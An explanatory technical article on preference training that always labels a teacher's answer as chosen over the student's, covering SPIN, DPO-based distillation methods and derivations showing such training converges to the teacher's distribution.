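# What happens when preference training assumes the teacher always beats the student

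## What does it mean to assume that the teacher always wins?

Preference training is a stage, usually late, in making a language model. The model learns from pairs of answers to the same prompt, with one answer labeled "chosen" and the other "rejected". Training raises the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. Usually, a person or another model first reads both answers and judges which is better. Some methods skip this comparison and take every chosen answer from a source the developer trusts and every rejected answer from the model in training.

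*Self-Play Fine-Tuning Converts Weak Language Models to Strong Language Models* (Chen, Deng and colleagues, 2024) includes a pair of this kind. Its method, SPIN, builds new such pairs in each of several rounds. The prompt is a question about which form of transport is most popular with commuters in Southampton, England. The chosen answer opens with a disclaimer about having no access to current data, then names buses as historically the most popular choice and adds that the city has good trains and taxis. The rejected answer states that 55 percent of commuters use cars, 23 percent use public transport, 12 percent use bikes and 10 percent walk.

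Chen and colleagues call the percentages "potentially hallucinations" in their caption, which is fair because the figures come with no source. But this suspicion played no part in the labelling. The bus answer is "chosen" because it was already in the dataset, and the other is "rejected" because the model wrote it. The label would have been the same if the model had reproduced the latest census table. The chosen answer says buses, while the rejected one says cars. If most Southampton commuters drive, the procedure has rejected the answer with the right conclusion, and none of its steps would detect this.

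The *teacher* is the source of the chosen answers. The *student* is the model in training, whose own sampled answers are labeled "rejected". The two answers and their ranking form a *preference pair*. A teacher can be a stronger model, a dataset that people wrote, or the same model with extra information that the student lacks. It is not always obvious which kind of teacher produced an answer. Chen and colleagues refer to human responses throughout their theory, but the data in their experiments came from UltraChat, a collection of about 1.4 million dialogues produced with OpenAI's Turbo models, so a chatbot very likely wrote the Southampton answer, including its disclaimer.

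### From comparisons to a loss

The mathematics of preference training started from real comparisons. Its basic assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives the probability that a judge prefers one answer to another:

$$p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are two answers, and $\succ$ means "is preferred to". The reward $r(x,y)$ measures how good answer $y$ is. The function $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns any number into a probability. If the two rewards are equal, the judge picks each answer half the time. If one reward is higher by 1, the judge picks that answer 73 percent of the time, and if it is higher by 3, 95 percent of the time.

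*Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula by assuming that a judge perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever looks larger. Under this assumption, a label is a noisy measurement that can come out either way, but across many labels the errors average out enough to estimate the rewards.

Developers used to exploit such labels in two steps. They fitted a separate reward model to the labels, then used reinforcement learning to raise the reward of the language model's answers, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it began. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way to do both at once. The best possible model under the penalised objective has a known form:

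$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\Big)$$

The *reference model* $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen copy, usually of the student before this training. The best model takes each answer's probability under the reference model and multiplies it by a factor that grows with the answer's reward. The constant $\beta$ sets the penalty for drifting from the reference model, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the model closer to it. $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one.

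Solving this equation for the reward gives

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x)$$

In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over every possible answer. But it is the same for both answers to a prompt, and the Bradley-Terry model uses only the difference between rewards, so it cancels. What remains, with the model in training in place of $\pi^*$, is the *implicit reward*, the log-ratio of an answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the reference model, multiplied by $\beta$. Putting it into the Bradley-Terry formula produces the loss of direct preference optimization, or DPO:

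$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma(u_w-u_l)\big],\qquad u_i=\beta\,\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i\mid x)\big)$$

The chosen answer is $y_w$ (for "wins") and the rejected one is $y_l$ (for "loses"). Their implicit rewards are $u_w$ and $u_l$, with the log-ratio written as a difference of two logarithms. The model in training is $\pi_\theta$, with parameters $\theta$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over pairs in the data. Training changes $\theta$ to make the loss small, which means making the chosen answer's implicit reward exceed the rejected one's.

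At the start, the student and the reference model are the same, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is $\log 2$, about 0.69. To use invented numbers for the Southampton pair, suppose that $\beta$ is 0.1 and that training makes the bus answer 150 times as likely as it was and the percentages answer 150 times less likely. The implicit rewards are then about 0.5 and −0.5, the gap is 1, and the loss has fallen to 0.31. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens (words or pieces of words), so for an answer of forty tokens, a factor of 150 is a change of only about 13 percent per token.

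This loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers, so the probability of the chosen answer can fall during training as long as that of the rejected answer falls faster. In *Lecture 6* of his course on post-training, Lambert shows this happening in a real run of a small open model. Rafailov and colleagues show that DPO gives the most weight to pairs where the implicit reward currently ranks the rejected answer above the chosen one. They call such a ranking incorrect, which is accurate if somebody has checked the label.

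### Origin labels and judged labels

The formula works the same way however the preferred answer was chosen. In Rafailov and colleagues' DPO pipeline, one model writes both answers and human labelers say which they prefer. According to Lambert, most DPO training now uses labels from a strong model instead. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) describes another popular recipe, in which the developer samples several answers from the student, often five, scores each with a reward model, and pairs the highest scorer with the lowest. All of these methods produce *judged labels*, meaning that a person or model compared or scored the answers, and either answer could have won before that step.

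An *origin label* depends only on who wrote the answer. *NeMo-Aligner* (2024), which describes NVIDIA's training toolkit, explains that SPIN labels the dataset's answer "chosen" and the generated one "rejected", and that its loss is identical to DPO's. Chen and colleagues nevertheless call SPIN and DPO "fundamentally different", because DPO rests on the Bradley-Terry model while SPIN trains the student to tell two sources apart. Both statements are right. With the logistic loss that Chen and colleagues use, the arithmetic is the same, but the implicit reward estimates what the judge likes when the labels are judged, whereas with origin labels it reflects, by their own account, the degree of belief that an answer came from the dataset and not from the student.

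Origin labels appeal to developers mostly because they cost less. Zeng and colleagues distinguish demonstration data, which pair each prompt with an expert's answer, from preference data, in which a labeler has also ranked one answer over another. Origin labels turn demonstration data into preference data without a labeler or a reward model, because the student can supply the losing answers. Chen and colleagues compared SPIN with a model trained with DPO on about 62,000 pairs evaluated by GPT-4. SPIN started from the same checkpoint and used 50,000 prompts from a dataset on which that checkpoint had already trained. Its average benchmark score was comparable to the DPO model's after one round and higher after two.

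In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training*, Xu, Rosset and colleagues take the same shortcut with models of different strengths, building pairs from the outputs of InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4. Lambert mentions a similar, more recent method in the recipe for the open model Olmo 3. That recipe follows work that pairs, for example, a chosen answer from a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with a rejected answer from a 0.6-billion-parameter one. The student writes neither answer in those pairs, so its own text is not automatically rejected.

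Early in training, origin labels are also right more often than wrong, though the margin can be smaller than one might guess. *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from the data-labelling toolmaker Argilla, audits a well-known set of 12,859 pairs that, in the tutorial's words, "just assumes" the GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 answer is always best. Argilla shuffled the order within each pair and had a GPT-4 Turbo model rate both answers. The ratings reversed about 2,000 pairs and tied about 4,000, confirming the original label in a little over half. The judge belonged to the same model family as the favoured teachers, so if it was biased toward their style, the real share of wrong labels is higher. The audit covers one fixed dataset. In a method like SPIN, the student improves each round while the teacher stays the same, so the labels are likely to get worse as the training succeeds.

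### What the rule might be claiming

Whether such errors matter depends on what a developer means by the rule, which the literature does not always make explicit. Read literally, the rule means that every teacher answer is better than the student's answer to the same prompt. Argilla's 2,000 reversed pairs show that this is false for at least one dataset, and it is hard to believe of any teacher that makes mistakes.

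A developer could make the weaker claim that teacher answers are better on average. Origin labels are then an easier-to-get but noisier substitute for judged ones, and a minority of wrong labels is acceptable. This seems to be what motivated SPIN. Chen and colleagues report "a persistent quality gap" between the dataset's answers and the student's, and illustrate it with the Southampton pair. This is an empirical claim about a particular teacher and student at a particular time, so it can be true in round one and false in round four.

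We can also treat the teacher's distribution (the probabilities with which it gives each possible answer) simply as the target, without claiming that the teacher's answers are better. A label then can't be wrong, because "chosen" means only "the teacher wrote this". This reading is enough for Chen and colleagues' theory, because their main theorem concerns when the student's distribution matches that of the data, regardless of the data's quality. But it makes preference training a form of imitation, and the results can be called "better" only if there is some separate reason to think the teacher's answers are good.

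The Southampton example also shows the difference between imitation and quality. After one round of SPIN, the student answers the same question with a disclaimer much like the teacher's, names public transport, drops the percentages, and also mentions ferries, cycling and walking. Chen and colleagues observe that this answer is closer to the dataset's and has more detail. The student now writes more like the teacher, but only a comparison of quality could show whether it is worse than the teacher, as good, or better.

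To answer that question, we can measure the *student win rate*, the share of comparisons in which a judge finds the student's answer better than the teacher's. *Parity* is a win rate of one half. Two writers with the same distribution are at parity by symmetry, whatever the judge or standard. But writers at parity can still have different distributions. For example, a terse student and a long-winded teacher can each win half the time and remain easy to tell apart. An origin label is then no better than a coin toss at identifying the better answer. Training would still continue, because the loss can fall as long as the two are distinguishable, and the student would keep replacing its own style with the teacher's with no expected gain in quality.

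This is why two failures that people often confuse need separate treatment. One is instability near the target, which arises when the student's answers become similar to the teacher's. *SPACE* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) considers the extreme case in which the two answers are identical. The gap between the implicit rewards is then zero whatever the parameters are, so the loss is constant and its gradient is zero. The paper connects this with experiments in which SPIN's average score peaked at the second iteration and then declined. *Triplets Better Than Pairs* (2026) gives a similar diagnosis.

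The other failure, which depends on the quality of the answers, is a target that is too low. Even a student that could write better answers than its teacher is trained to match the teacher's distribution, which Chen and colleagues acknowledge "inherently imposes a ceiling" on performance. Fixing the instability doesn't remove this ceiling. Wang and colleagues prove that their replacement loss converges stably, but it still converges to the distribution of the teacher's data.

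## Which training methods build the assumption in?

A training method assumes that the teacher always wins if no answer the student writes could be the chosen one. SPIN makes this assumption, as do several methods that distil a large model into a small one. Most of what researchers call iterative DPO does not, and neither does the method used to train the best-known "distilled DPO" model.

### SPIN, round by round

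SPIN starts from a model that has already gone through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example answers, and it uses the same examples again. If $p_{\theta_t}$ is the student at the start of round $t$, a round goes like this:

1. The student writes an answer $y'$ to each prompt $x$ in the dataset.
2. Each $y'$ becomes the rejected answer in a pair, and the dataset's answer $y$ becomes the chosen one.
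3. Training starts from the student's current weights and searches for parameters $\theta$ that make the loss below as small as possible.
4. The new weights replace the old ones. In the next round they produce the rejected answers and also serve as the reference model.

Chen and colleagues write the loss as

$$L_{\text{SPIN}}(\theta,\theta_t)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ell\left(\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)}-\lambda\log\frac{p_\theta(y'\mid x)}{p_{\theta_t}(y'\mid x)}\right)\right]$$

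The constant $\lambda$ corresponds to $\beta$ in DPO, and $\ell$ is a convex, decreasing function. Chen and colleagues chose the logistic function, $\ell(z)=\log(1+e^{-z})$, which makes this the DPO loss. Their theory also covers the hinge loss, $\max(0,1-z)$, but SPIN would no longer match DPO if it used that. They avoided the simplest option, $\ell(z)=-z$, because it has no lower bound, so training could push down the score of the student's answers without limit.

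The fourth step makes SPIN behave differently from an ordinary DPO run even when the formula is the same. DPO normally keeps one reference model throughout, so the implicit reward measures the total change since training began. SPIN resets the reference model to the current student at the start of each round, which returns both implicit rewards to zero and the loss to $\log 2$, however far the student has already moved. The penalty for drifting therefore restrains the student only within a round, and over several rounds the student can move much further from the original model.

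Chen and colleagues' experiments also depart slightly from the steps above. They made two passes over the data in each round. From the second round on, they added the previous round's samples to the new ones, which doubled the number of pairs to 100,000. Half of the rejected answers therefore came from an older version of the student. If the student has improved since then, the labels on those older pairs are more likely to be right, but the pairs contain less information about its present mistakes. *NeMo-Aligner* leaves the old samples out.

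Because OpenAI's models produced the UltraChat answers, these experiments were in practice close to distillation from a stronger model.

### A game in which both players are the same model

Chen and colleagues derive the loss from a game between a main player and an opponent. The main player is a function $f(x,y)$ that scores answers, and it tries to give the dataset's answers higher scores than the opponent's. The opponent is a language model, and it tries to write answers that the main player scores highly. It pays a penalty, set by $\lambda$, for moving away from its previous version $p_{\theta_t}$. This is the same kind of penalised problem that leads to DPO, so its solution has the same form:

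$$\hat p(y\mid x)\propto p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(f_{t+1}(x,y)/\lambda\big)$$

SPIN needs only one network, rather than one for each player, because it restricts the main player to scores of the form $f(x,y)=\lambda\log\big(p_\theta(y\mid x)/p_{\theta_t}(y\mid x)\big)$. When we substitute this score into the solution for the opponent's best response, $p_{\theta_t}$ cancels and leaves $p_\theta$. For example, if $\lambda$ is 0.1 and the main player gives an answer a score of 0.5, the opponent should make that answer $e^{5}$, or about 148, times as likely as it was under $p_{\theta_t}$. The main player's weights already do this, since the score is 0.1 times the logarithm of that ratio. Training the main player therefore also produces the next opponent, and "updating the opponent" just means copying the weights.

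The idea comes from generative adversarial networks, in which a generator produces samples and a separate discriminator tries to tell them from real data. Zeng and colleagues compare SPIN with adversarial imitation methods that also give the discriminator its own parameters. In SPIN, successive versions of one language model play both roles, and the last main player is the final trained model.

Neither player's goal depends on answer quality, so any consistent difference between the student's answers and the dataset's helps the main player tell them apart, even if it makes the student's answers better. If the student cited sources and the dataset never did, for example, its answers would be easy to recognise, and the main player would learn to score citations low.

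*Self-Play Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models for Text-to-Image Generation* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies the same game to image generators that work by removing noise step by step. The chosen images were winners from Pick-a-Pic, a dataset of human preferences between images. People had preferred them to other images in the dataset, not to the student's.

### Distillation from a larger model

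The simplest way to distil a model whose inner workings are hidden is to fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers. Preference-based distillation adds the student's own answers as examples of what to avoid.

*PLaD* (2024) calls the results "pseudo-preference pairs". It splits a dataset in half and fine-tunes both teacher and student on the first half. Both models then answer the prompts in the second half, once each, and the teacher's answer becomes the chosen one. The justification is a "reliable assumption" that the teacher writes better because it has greater capacity. The basic loss doesn't use a reference model:

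$$L=\max\big(0,\ \beta-\log P_\theta(\hat y_+\mid x)+\log P_\theta(\hat y_-\mid x)\big)$$

Here $\hat y_+$ is the teacher's answer, $\hat y_-$ is the student's, and $\beta$ is a margin. A pair stops affecting training once the log-probability of the teacher's answer exceeds that of the student's answer by $\beta$. A second version multiplies the margin by the difference between two quality scores. If the student's answer scores higher, the required margin becomes negative and the pair usually has little effect, but this version never swaps the labels.

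*PLaD* also reports how often a reward model trained on human preferences agreed that the teacher's answer was better. With a LLaMA-2 teacher of 13 billion parameters and a student of 7 billion, the reward model agreed in 65 percent of pairs for summaries of Reddit posts and 54 percent for helpful dialogue. With smaller GPT-Neo models, the figures were 61 and 55 percent. By this measure, 35 to 46 percent of the labels were wrong before preference training began.

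The reward model was only 71 percent accurate on summaries and 69 percent on dialogue. Random errors pull a measured win rate toward one half. If the errors affected teacher and student equally, the LLaMA-2 teacher's true win rate would be about 85 percent for summaries and 60 percent for dialogue. This rough correction suggests that the assumption was reasonable for summaries and poor for dialogue. Training also helped more on summaries, where the LLaMA-2 student's win rate against human-written reference texts rose by 7 points, compared with 2 on dialogue.

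*PLaD* tested whether checking the labels would help by letting the reward model reorder some of the pairs, and found only a marginal gain. This is decent evidence for the simpler rule of always preferring the teacher's answer, particularly because a reward model also did the final scoring, which should have favoured the reordered pairs. The gain for LLaMA-2 was larger on summaries, where the origin labels were already more accurate. We would expect the opposite if wrong labels were the main problem. Perhaps the two dialogue answers were often so close in quality that the label hardly mattered.

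The dialogue student had a win rate of 27.7 percent against the reference texts, slightly above its teacher's 27.0 percent. On a test set of 6,600 prompts, chance could explain this difference. *PLaD* lists as a limitation that the assumption "might not hold when the student model is very carefully trained" and might then limit the student's performance.

Li, Gu and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Preference Knowledge Distillation for Large Language Models*, use the same labels with a different reference model. Their method, DPKD, needs a teacher whose probabilities are available, and puts the teacher itself in the reference model's place. The loss keeps DPO's form, with this implicit reward:

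$$u(y)=\frac{\beta}{|y|}\,\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{te}}(y\mid x)}$$

The student is $\pi_\theta$ and the teacher is $\pi_{\text{te}}$. Dividing by the answer's length $|y|$ counteracts a tendency toward short answers. An answer's implicit reward is positive only if the student gives it more probability than the teacher does. As Li and colleagues write the algorithm, both models produce new answers for every batch, so the rejected answers reflect the current student. The algorithm never compares the quality of the two models' answers.

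Li and colleagues tested DPKD on GPT-2 and OPT models, scoring answers by their overlap with a reference text. By this crude measure, a GPT-2 student with 340 million parameters equalled its 1.5-billion-parameter teacher on two of three test sets, but DPKD would still have labelled the student's next answer as worse than the teacher's.

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *daDPO*, justify their labels by assuming that the teacher is an optimal policy, meaning that no model could do better. They sample one answer from the student for each of about 50,000 prompts, fine-tune the student on the teacher's answers, and then train on the pairs. They found the teacher alone unsatisfactory as a reference, because nothing then holds the student near its starting point. Their implicit reward therefore has two parts:

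$$u(y)=\beta_1\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta_2\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{te}}(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the fine-tuned student. Setting $\beta_2$ to zero gives ordinary DPO, and setting $\beta_1$ to zero gives DPKD's loss without the division by length. A pair also gets less weight if the teacher assigns the student's answer a relatively high probability. This is a kind of check on the assumption that the teacher's answer is better, but it relies on the teacher's own probabilities, which measure how much an answer resembles the teacher's own output more than how good the answer is.

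At first, the rule was usually right for the students in this experiment. One student was a copy of the 7-billion-parameter Vicuna model with 20 percent of its parameters removed, and its teacher was the intact model. GPT-4o compared their answers to 300 held-out prompts. With ties counted as half a win, the student's win rate was 25 percent before training and 46 percent after training with daDPO. Another student, with half its parameters removed, started at only 7 percent. For the first student, a second round under the same rule would have started with labels only slightly more accurate than chance.

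### A critic that learns the same rule

In the methods so far, the origin label goes straight into the student's loss. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models*, put a second model in between. Their method is called generative adversarial distillation, or GAD. It trains a critic $D$, which starts as a copy of the student with an extra output layer that produces a single score. The student $G$ and the critic then play against each other:

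$$\max_{G}\min_{D}\ \mathbb{E}\big[-\log\sigma\big(D(y_t)-D(G(x))\big)\big]$$

At each step the student writes several answers to a prompt and the critic scores them. Reinforcement learning makes the answers with above-average scores more likely. The critic then trains on new pairs with a Bradley-Terry loss that always treats the teacher's answer $y_t$ as the winner. If the critic scores a student answer above the teacher's, its next update treats that as an error to correct.

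The critic has to keep learning. When Chi and colleagues froze it and continued to train the student, the student learned to exploit it within about 300 steps and produced answers of up to 1,300 tokens. When the critic kept learning, training stayed stable for thousands of steps. *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* (2026) shows that the critic's reward depends explicitly on which student answers it trains against. A high score thus means roughly "more like the teacher than this student usually is", and the same answer could score differently later in training.

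GAD takes a lot of compute because it trains two large models and samples constantly. To reduce this, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SODA*, go back to fixed pairs, and report that training is ten times faster with similar results. The student answers every prompt once before any training. It then trains briefly on the teacher's answers, and ordinary DPO follows with the student's early answers as the rejected ones. *SODA* gives a good reason to use the student's own text. A bad answer from an unrelated model may contain mistakes that this student would never make, while its own answers show what it tends to do. But this only shows that the pairs are informative. To label the teacher's answer as the better one, *SODA* relies on the claim that a small model's untrained answers are "almost strictly inferior" to the teacher's.

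Chi and colleagues' results make this claim doubtful for the larger students. Both papers use GPT-5-Chat as the teacher and train students of up to 14 billion parameters. Chi and colleagues had GPT-4o score answers on a scale where 50 means equal to GPT-4o's own. Before any distillation, the 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 50.0 on the main test set and the teacher scored 51.7. On a set of 80 other questions, the student scored 50.0 and the teacher 49.9. These are averages from a single judge and don't show which model did better on each prompt, but a model that was almost always worse would be unlikely to have nearly the same average score. After GAD, the student scored 52.1 on the main test set, slightly above the teacher, even though the critic had treated the teacher's answers as better until the end of training.

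### Iterative and "distilled" DPO

"Iterative DPO" means only that a developer runs DPO in several rounds with new answers in each. Usually, a judge or reward model picks the best and worst of the current student's answers in each round, so both the chosen and rejected answers come from the student. Chen and colleagues mention two early examples, one built on the Pairwise Cringe Loss and the other on "self-rewarding" models, in which the student also acts as the judge. They note that SPIN differs from both because it needs no feedback from a judge or reward model. Direct Nash Optimization can include a teacher's answers too, but a judge scores them alongside the student's, so they don't automatically win.

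Iterative DPO makes the assumption only when the winner is fixed in advance, as in SPIN. *PLaD* suggests that iterative methods might raise its ceiling, but new samples wouldn't help without new judgments of which response is better, because labels based on where a response came from get less accurate as the student improves.

"Distilled DPO" is similarly ambiguous. Zhang and colleagues use the term for pairs in which the teacher beats the student, and cite the chat model Zephyr as an example. But *Zephyr* (2023) describes training on a dataset of AI feedback. According to *Understanding Reference Policies in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024), that dataset holds four answers to each prompt from different models, all scored by GPT-4. The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one, and the rejected one was picked at random from the other three. The labels Zephyr distilled were therefore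 GPT-4's judgments of the answers, and any of the four models could win.

More recent work uses DPO for distillation without assuming that the teacher is always better. *BOUND* (Niu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) trains agents that search for information in several steps. A teacher model examines each step that the student took. If the search failed and the teacher can identify a specific mistake, its correction becomes the chosen answer. If it finds no clear mistake, it abstains and there is no pair. When the student reaches a correct answer that the evidence supports, that answer is chosen over an unnecessary further search that the teacher made up. *Don't Discard Your Rollouts* (2026) pairs correct with incorrect responses, so the label depends on correctness.

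Conversely, a method can build in the assumption without using preference pairs. *VISTA* (2026) identifies a "teacher-superiority assumption" in on-policy distillation where the teacher is the same model as the student but is given a reference solution.

The table shows who decides the label in each method, with "Origin" standing for an origin label.

| Method | Chosen answer | Rejected answer | Who decides the label | Are rejected answers refreshed? |
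|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | Fine-tuning dataset | Current student, plus samples from the round before | Origin | Every round |
| SPIN for diffusion models | Winning images from a preference dataset | Current student | Origin | Every round |
| PLaD | Larger model | Student after first fine-tuning | Origin | No |
| DPKD | Larger model | Current student | Origin | Every batch |
| daDPO | Larger or unpruned model | Student before training | Origin, with weights from the teacher's probabilities | No |
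| SODA | GPT-5-Chat | Student before training | Origin | No |
| GAD | GPT-5-Chat | Current student | Origin, through a critic | Every step |
| Zephyr | Best-scored of four models' answers | Random pick from the other three | GPT-4 | No |
| Iterative DPO, usual form | Student's higher-scored answer | Student's lower-scored answer | Judge or reward model | Every round |
| BOUND | Teacher's correction, or student's correct answer | Student's mistaken step, or a needless search | Teacher's assessment and the search's outcome | No |

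## Why does training stop at the teacher's level?

A student trained on origin labels learns how its answers differ from the teacher's, so once it writes exactly as the teacher does, it has nothing left to learn. Chen and colleagues formalized this for SPIN in two theorems. One identifies where training can stop, and the other gives how far a single round moves the student.

### The resting point

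Both theorems need assumptions. Besides being convex and decreasing, the loss function $\ell$ must have a negative slope at zero. Some setting of the student's parameters must also reproduce the teacher's distribution exactly. Chen and colleagues then prove two statements:

1. If the student already has the teacher's distribution, its current parameters are a global minimum of the SPIN loss, for any $\lambda$.
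2. If the two distributions differ, there is some $\lambda$ for which the current parameters are not a global minimum.

The proof of statement 1 uses symmetry. When both sources have the same distribution, swapping the chosen and rejected answers leaves the average loss unchanged. So if new parameters produce a gap $z$ between the implicit rewards of a pair, the gap $-z$ is equally likely. The loss is convex in the gap, so its average over $z$ and $-z is at least its value at zero, which is the current student's gap on every pair. Therefore, no change of parameters can lower the average loss.

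For statement 2, suppose we replaced the student with the teacher outright. As $\lambda$ rises from zero, the loss after this replacement starts to fall at a rate proportional to

$$\text{KL}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_t)+\text{KL}(p_t\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}})$$

where $p_t$ is the student at the start of round $t$. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one distribution differs from another, and is zero only when they are the same. So while any difference remains, the student can lower the loss by becoming the teacher.

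Statement 2 guarantees only that some $\lambda$ works, and the developer may be using a different one. The theorem about single rounds removes this limitation for the logistic loss.

### How far one round goes

Take one prompt and any two answers to it, $a$ and $b$. They can end up in a pair in two ways. Either the teacher wrote $a$ and the student wrote $b$, or the reverse. The probabilities of these events are

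$$A=p_{\text{teacher}}(a)\,p_t(b),\qquad B=p_{\text{teacher}}(b)\,p_t(a)$$

Let $f(y)$ be the implicit reward of answer $y$, and let $z=f(a)-f(b)$. Together the two cases add this much to the average loss:

$$A\log(1+e^{-z})+B\log(1+e^{z})$$

Setting the derivative to zero gives $e^z=A/B$, or

$$f(a)-f(b)=\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(a)}{p_t(a)}-\log\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(b)}{p_t(b)}$$

This has to hold for every two answers at once. The best $f(y)$ is therefore $\log\big(p_{\text{teacher}}(y)/p_t(y)\big)$, plus a constant that depends only on the prompt. But in SPIN, $f(y)$ is also $\lambda$ times the log-ratio of the new student to the old one. Equating the two expressions gives the update:

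$$p_{t+1}(y\mid x)\ \propto\ p_t(y\mid x)\left(\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y\mid x)}{p_t(y\mid x)}\right)^{1/\lambda}$$

The theorem requires that the student can represent the distribution on the right and that training finds the global minimum. Training then makes an answer more likely if the teacher gives it more often than the student does, and less likely if the teacher gives it less often. The student stays the same only if the ratio is 1 for every answer, meaning it already matches the teacher. This is true for every positive $\lambda$.

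The size of each update depends on $\lambda$. Apart from the constant that makes probabilities sum to one, $\log p_{t+1}$ is a weighted average of the teacher's log-probability, with weight $1/\lambda$, and the old student's, with weight $1-1/\lambda$. If $\lambda$ is 1, one exact update copies the teacher. If $\lambda$ is 2, each update closes half of the remaining gap in log-probabilities, and if it is 5, one fifth. If $\lambda$ is below one half, exact updates overshoot the teacher by more each time and diverge.

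Chen and colleagues also work out the lowest loss a round could reach, which is $\log 2$ minus a term that measures how easily one could tell which answer in a pair the teacher wrote. If the student matches the teacher, that term is zero, so the lowest possible loss is $\log 2$. Every round starts at $\log 2$, so training can't lower the loss any further.

### A ratio with no quality in it

The *density ratio* $p_{\text{teacher}}(y)/p_t(y)$ is the teacher's probability of writing answer $y$ divided by the student's. According to the derivation above, this ratio is the only information the loss can extract from origin labels, however many pairs the developer collects.

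Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) arrive at the same quantity in *How to Leverage Demonstration Data in Alignment for Large Language Model?* by treating the task as classification, with the dataset's answers in one class and the student's in the other. A standard result in statistics is that the best possible classifier's score is the log density ratio, up to a constant. They use this result to build SPIN-like methods from six classification losses, including the logistic and hinge losses. In all six methods, the reward is an estimate of the density ratio.

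If a judge had labeled the pairs, $A$ and $B$ would also include the chance that the judge prefers $a$ to $b$. If both answers also came from the same model, the sampling probabilities would cancel and leave only the judge's preference.

Could a better loss function get around this? Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*, sort SPIN and its variants by the distance from the teacher that each one minimises. SPIN with a linear loss minimises total variation distance, and with the logistic loss it minimises a KL divergence. Their own method, SPIF, minimises a form of chi-squared divergence. These distances penalise differences in different ways, but all of them are zero only when the student matches the teacher. SPIF's ideal reward is

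$$r(y)=\frac{1}{c}\cdot\frac{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)-p_t(y)}{p_{\text{teacher}}(y)+p_t(y)}$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. This is the density ratio again, squeezed into the range from $-1/c$ to $1/c$.

Li and colleagues proposed the bounded reward partly because the dataset's answer may be no better than the student's, or may be partly worse, on a "nontrivial subset" of prompts. They argue that an unbounded reward can overfit to such pairs. The bound limits how much one bad label can change the student, but the label still moves the student toward the teacher.

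### An example with three answers

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers: a good one worth 1, a middling one worth 0.5 and a useless one worth 0. Let $\lambda$ be 2, so each new probability is proportional to $\sqrt{p_t\,p_{\text{teacher}}}$. The table shows how one perfect round of training changes a student that is worse than the teacher and one that is better.

| | Good | Middling | Useless | Mean quality |
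|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Weak student, before | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Weak student, after | 0.35 | 0.44 | 0.22 | 0.56 |
| Strong student, before | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.875 |
| Strong student, after | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 0.80 |

For the weak student, the three square roots are 0.316, 0.4 and 0.2. Dividing each by their sum, 0.916, gives the new probabilities. Over the next two rounds, both students' mean quality moves toward 0.70. The weak student's rises to 0.64 and then 0.67, while the strong student's falls to 0.75 and then 0.72.

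The density ratios show why the same procedure helps one student and harms the other. For the weak student, the log-ratios of the good, middling and useless answers are 0.92, 0 and −1.39. This happens to be their order of quality, so a developer looking at the implicit rewards would think they measured quality. For the strong student, the log-ratios are −0.47, 0.98 and 0.69. The useless answer gets a higher reward than the good one because the teacher gives it twice as often as the student does.

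Among pairs whose answers differ in quality, the origin label is wrong 20 percent of the time for the weak student and 78 percent of the time for the strong one. But these error rates don't affect the update. If we decided that the useless answer was the best, every probability in the table would stay the same and only the last column would change.

### What the rejected answers contribute

At the first step of a round, the rejected answers have no effect on average, so they don't cause the strong student's decline at that step, even though training marks its good answers as bad.

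The gap between implicit rewards is then still zero on every pair, and at zero the slope of the logistic loss is $-1/2$. The expected gradient is therefore

$$\nabla L_{\text{SPIN}}=-\frac{\lambda}{2}\Big(\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_{\text{teacher}}}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y\mid x)\big]-\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p_t}\big[\nabla\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)\big]\Big)$$

The last term is the average effect of the rejected answers. Because the student itself wrote them, it equals

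$$\sum_{y'}p_\theta(y'\mid x)\,\nabla\log p_\theta(y'\mid x)=\sum_{y'}\nabla p_\theta(y'\mid x)=\nabla 1=0$$

Training pushes each answer down in proportion to how often the student writes it. Since the probabilities sum to one, these pushes cancel out, and the remaining gradient is $\lambda/2$ times the gradient of supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's answers.

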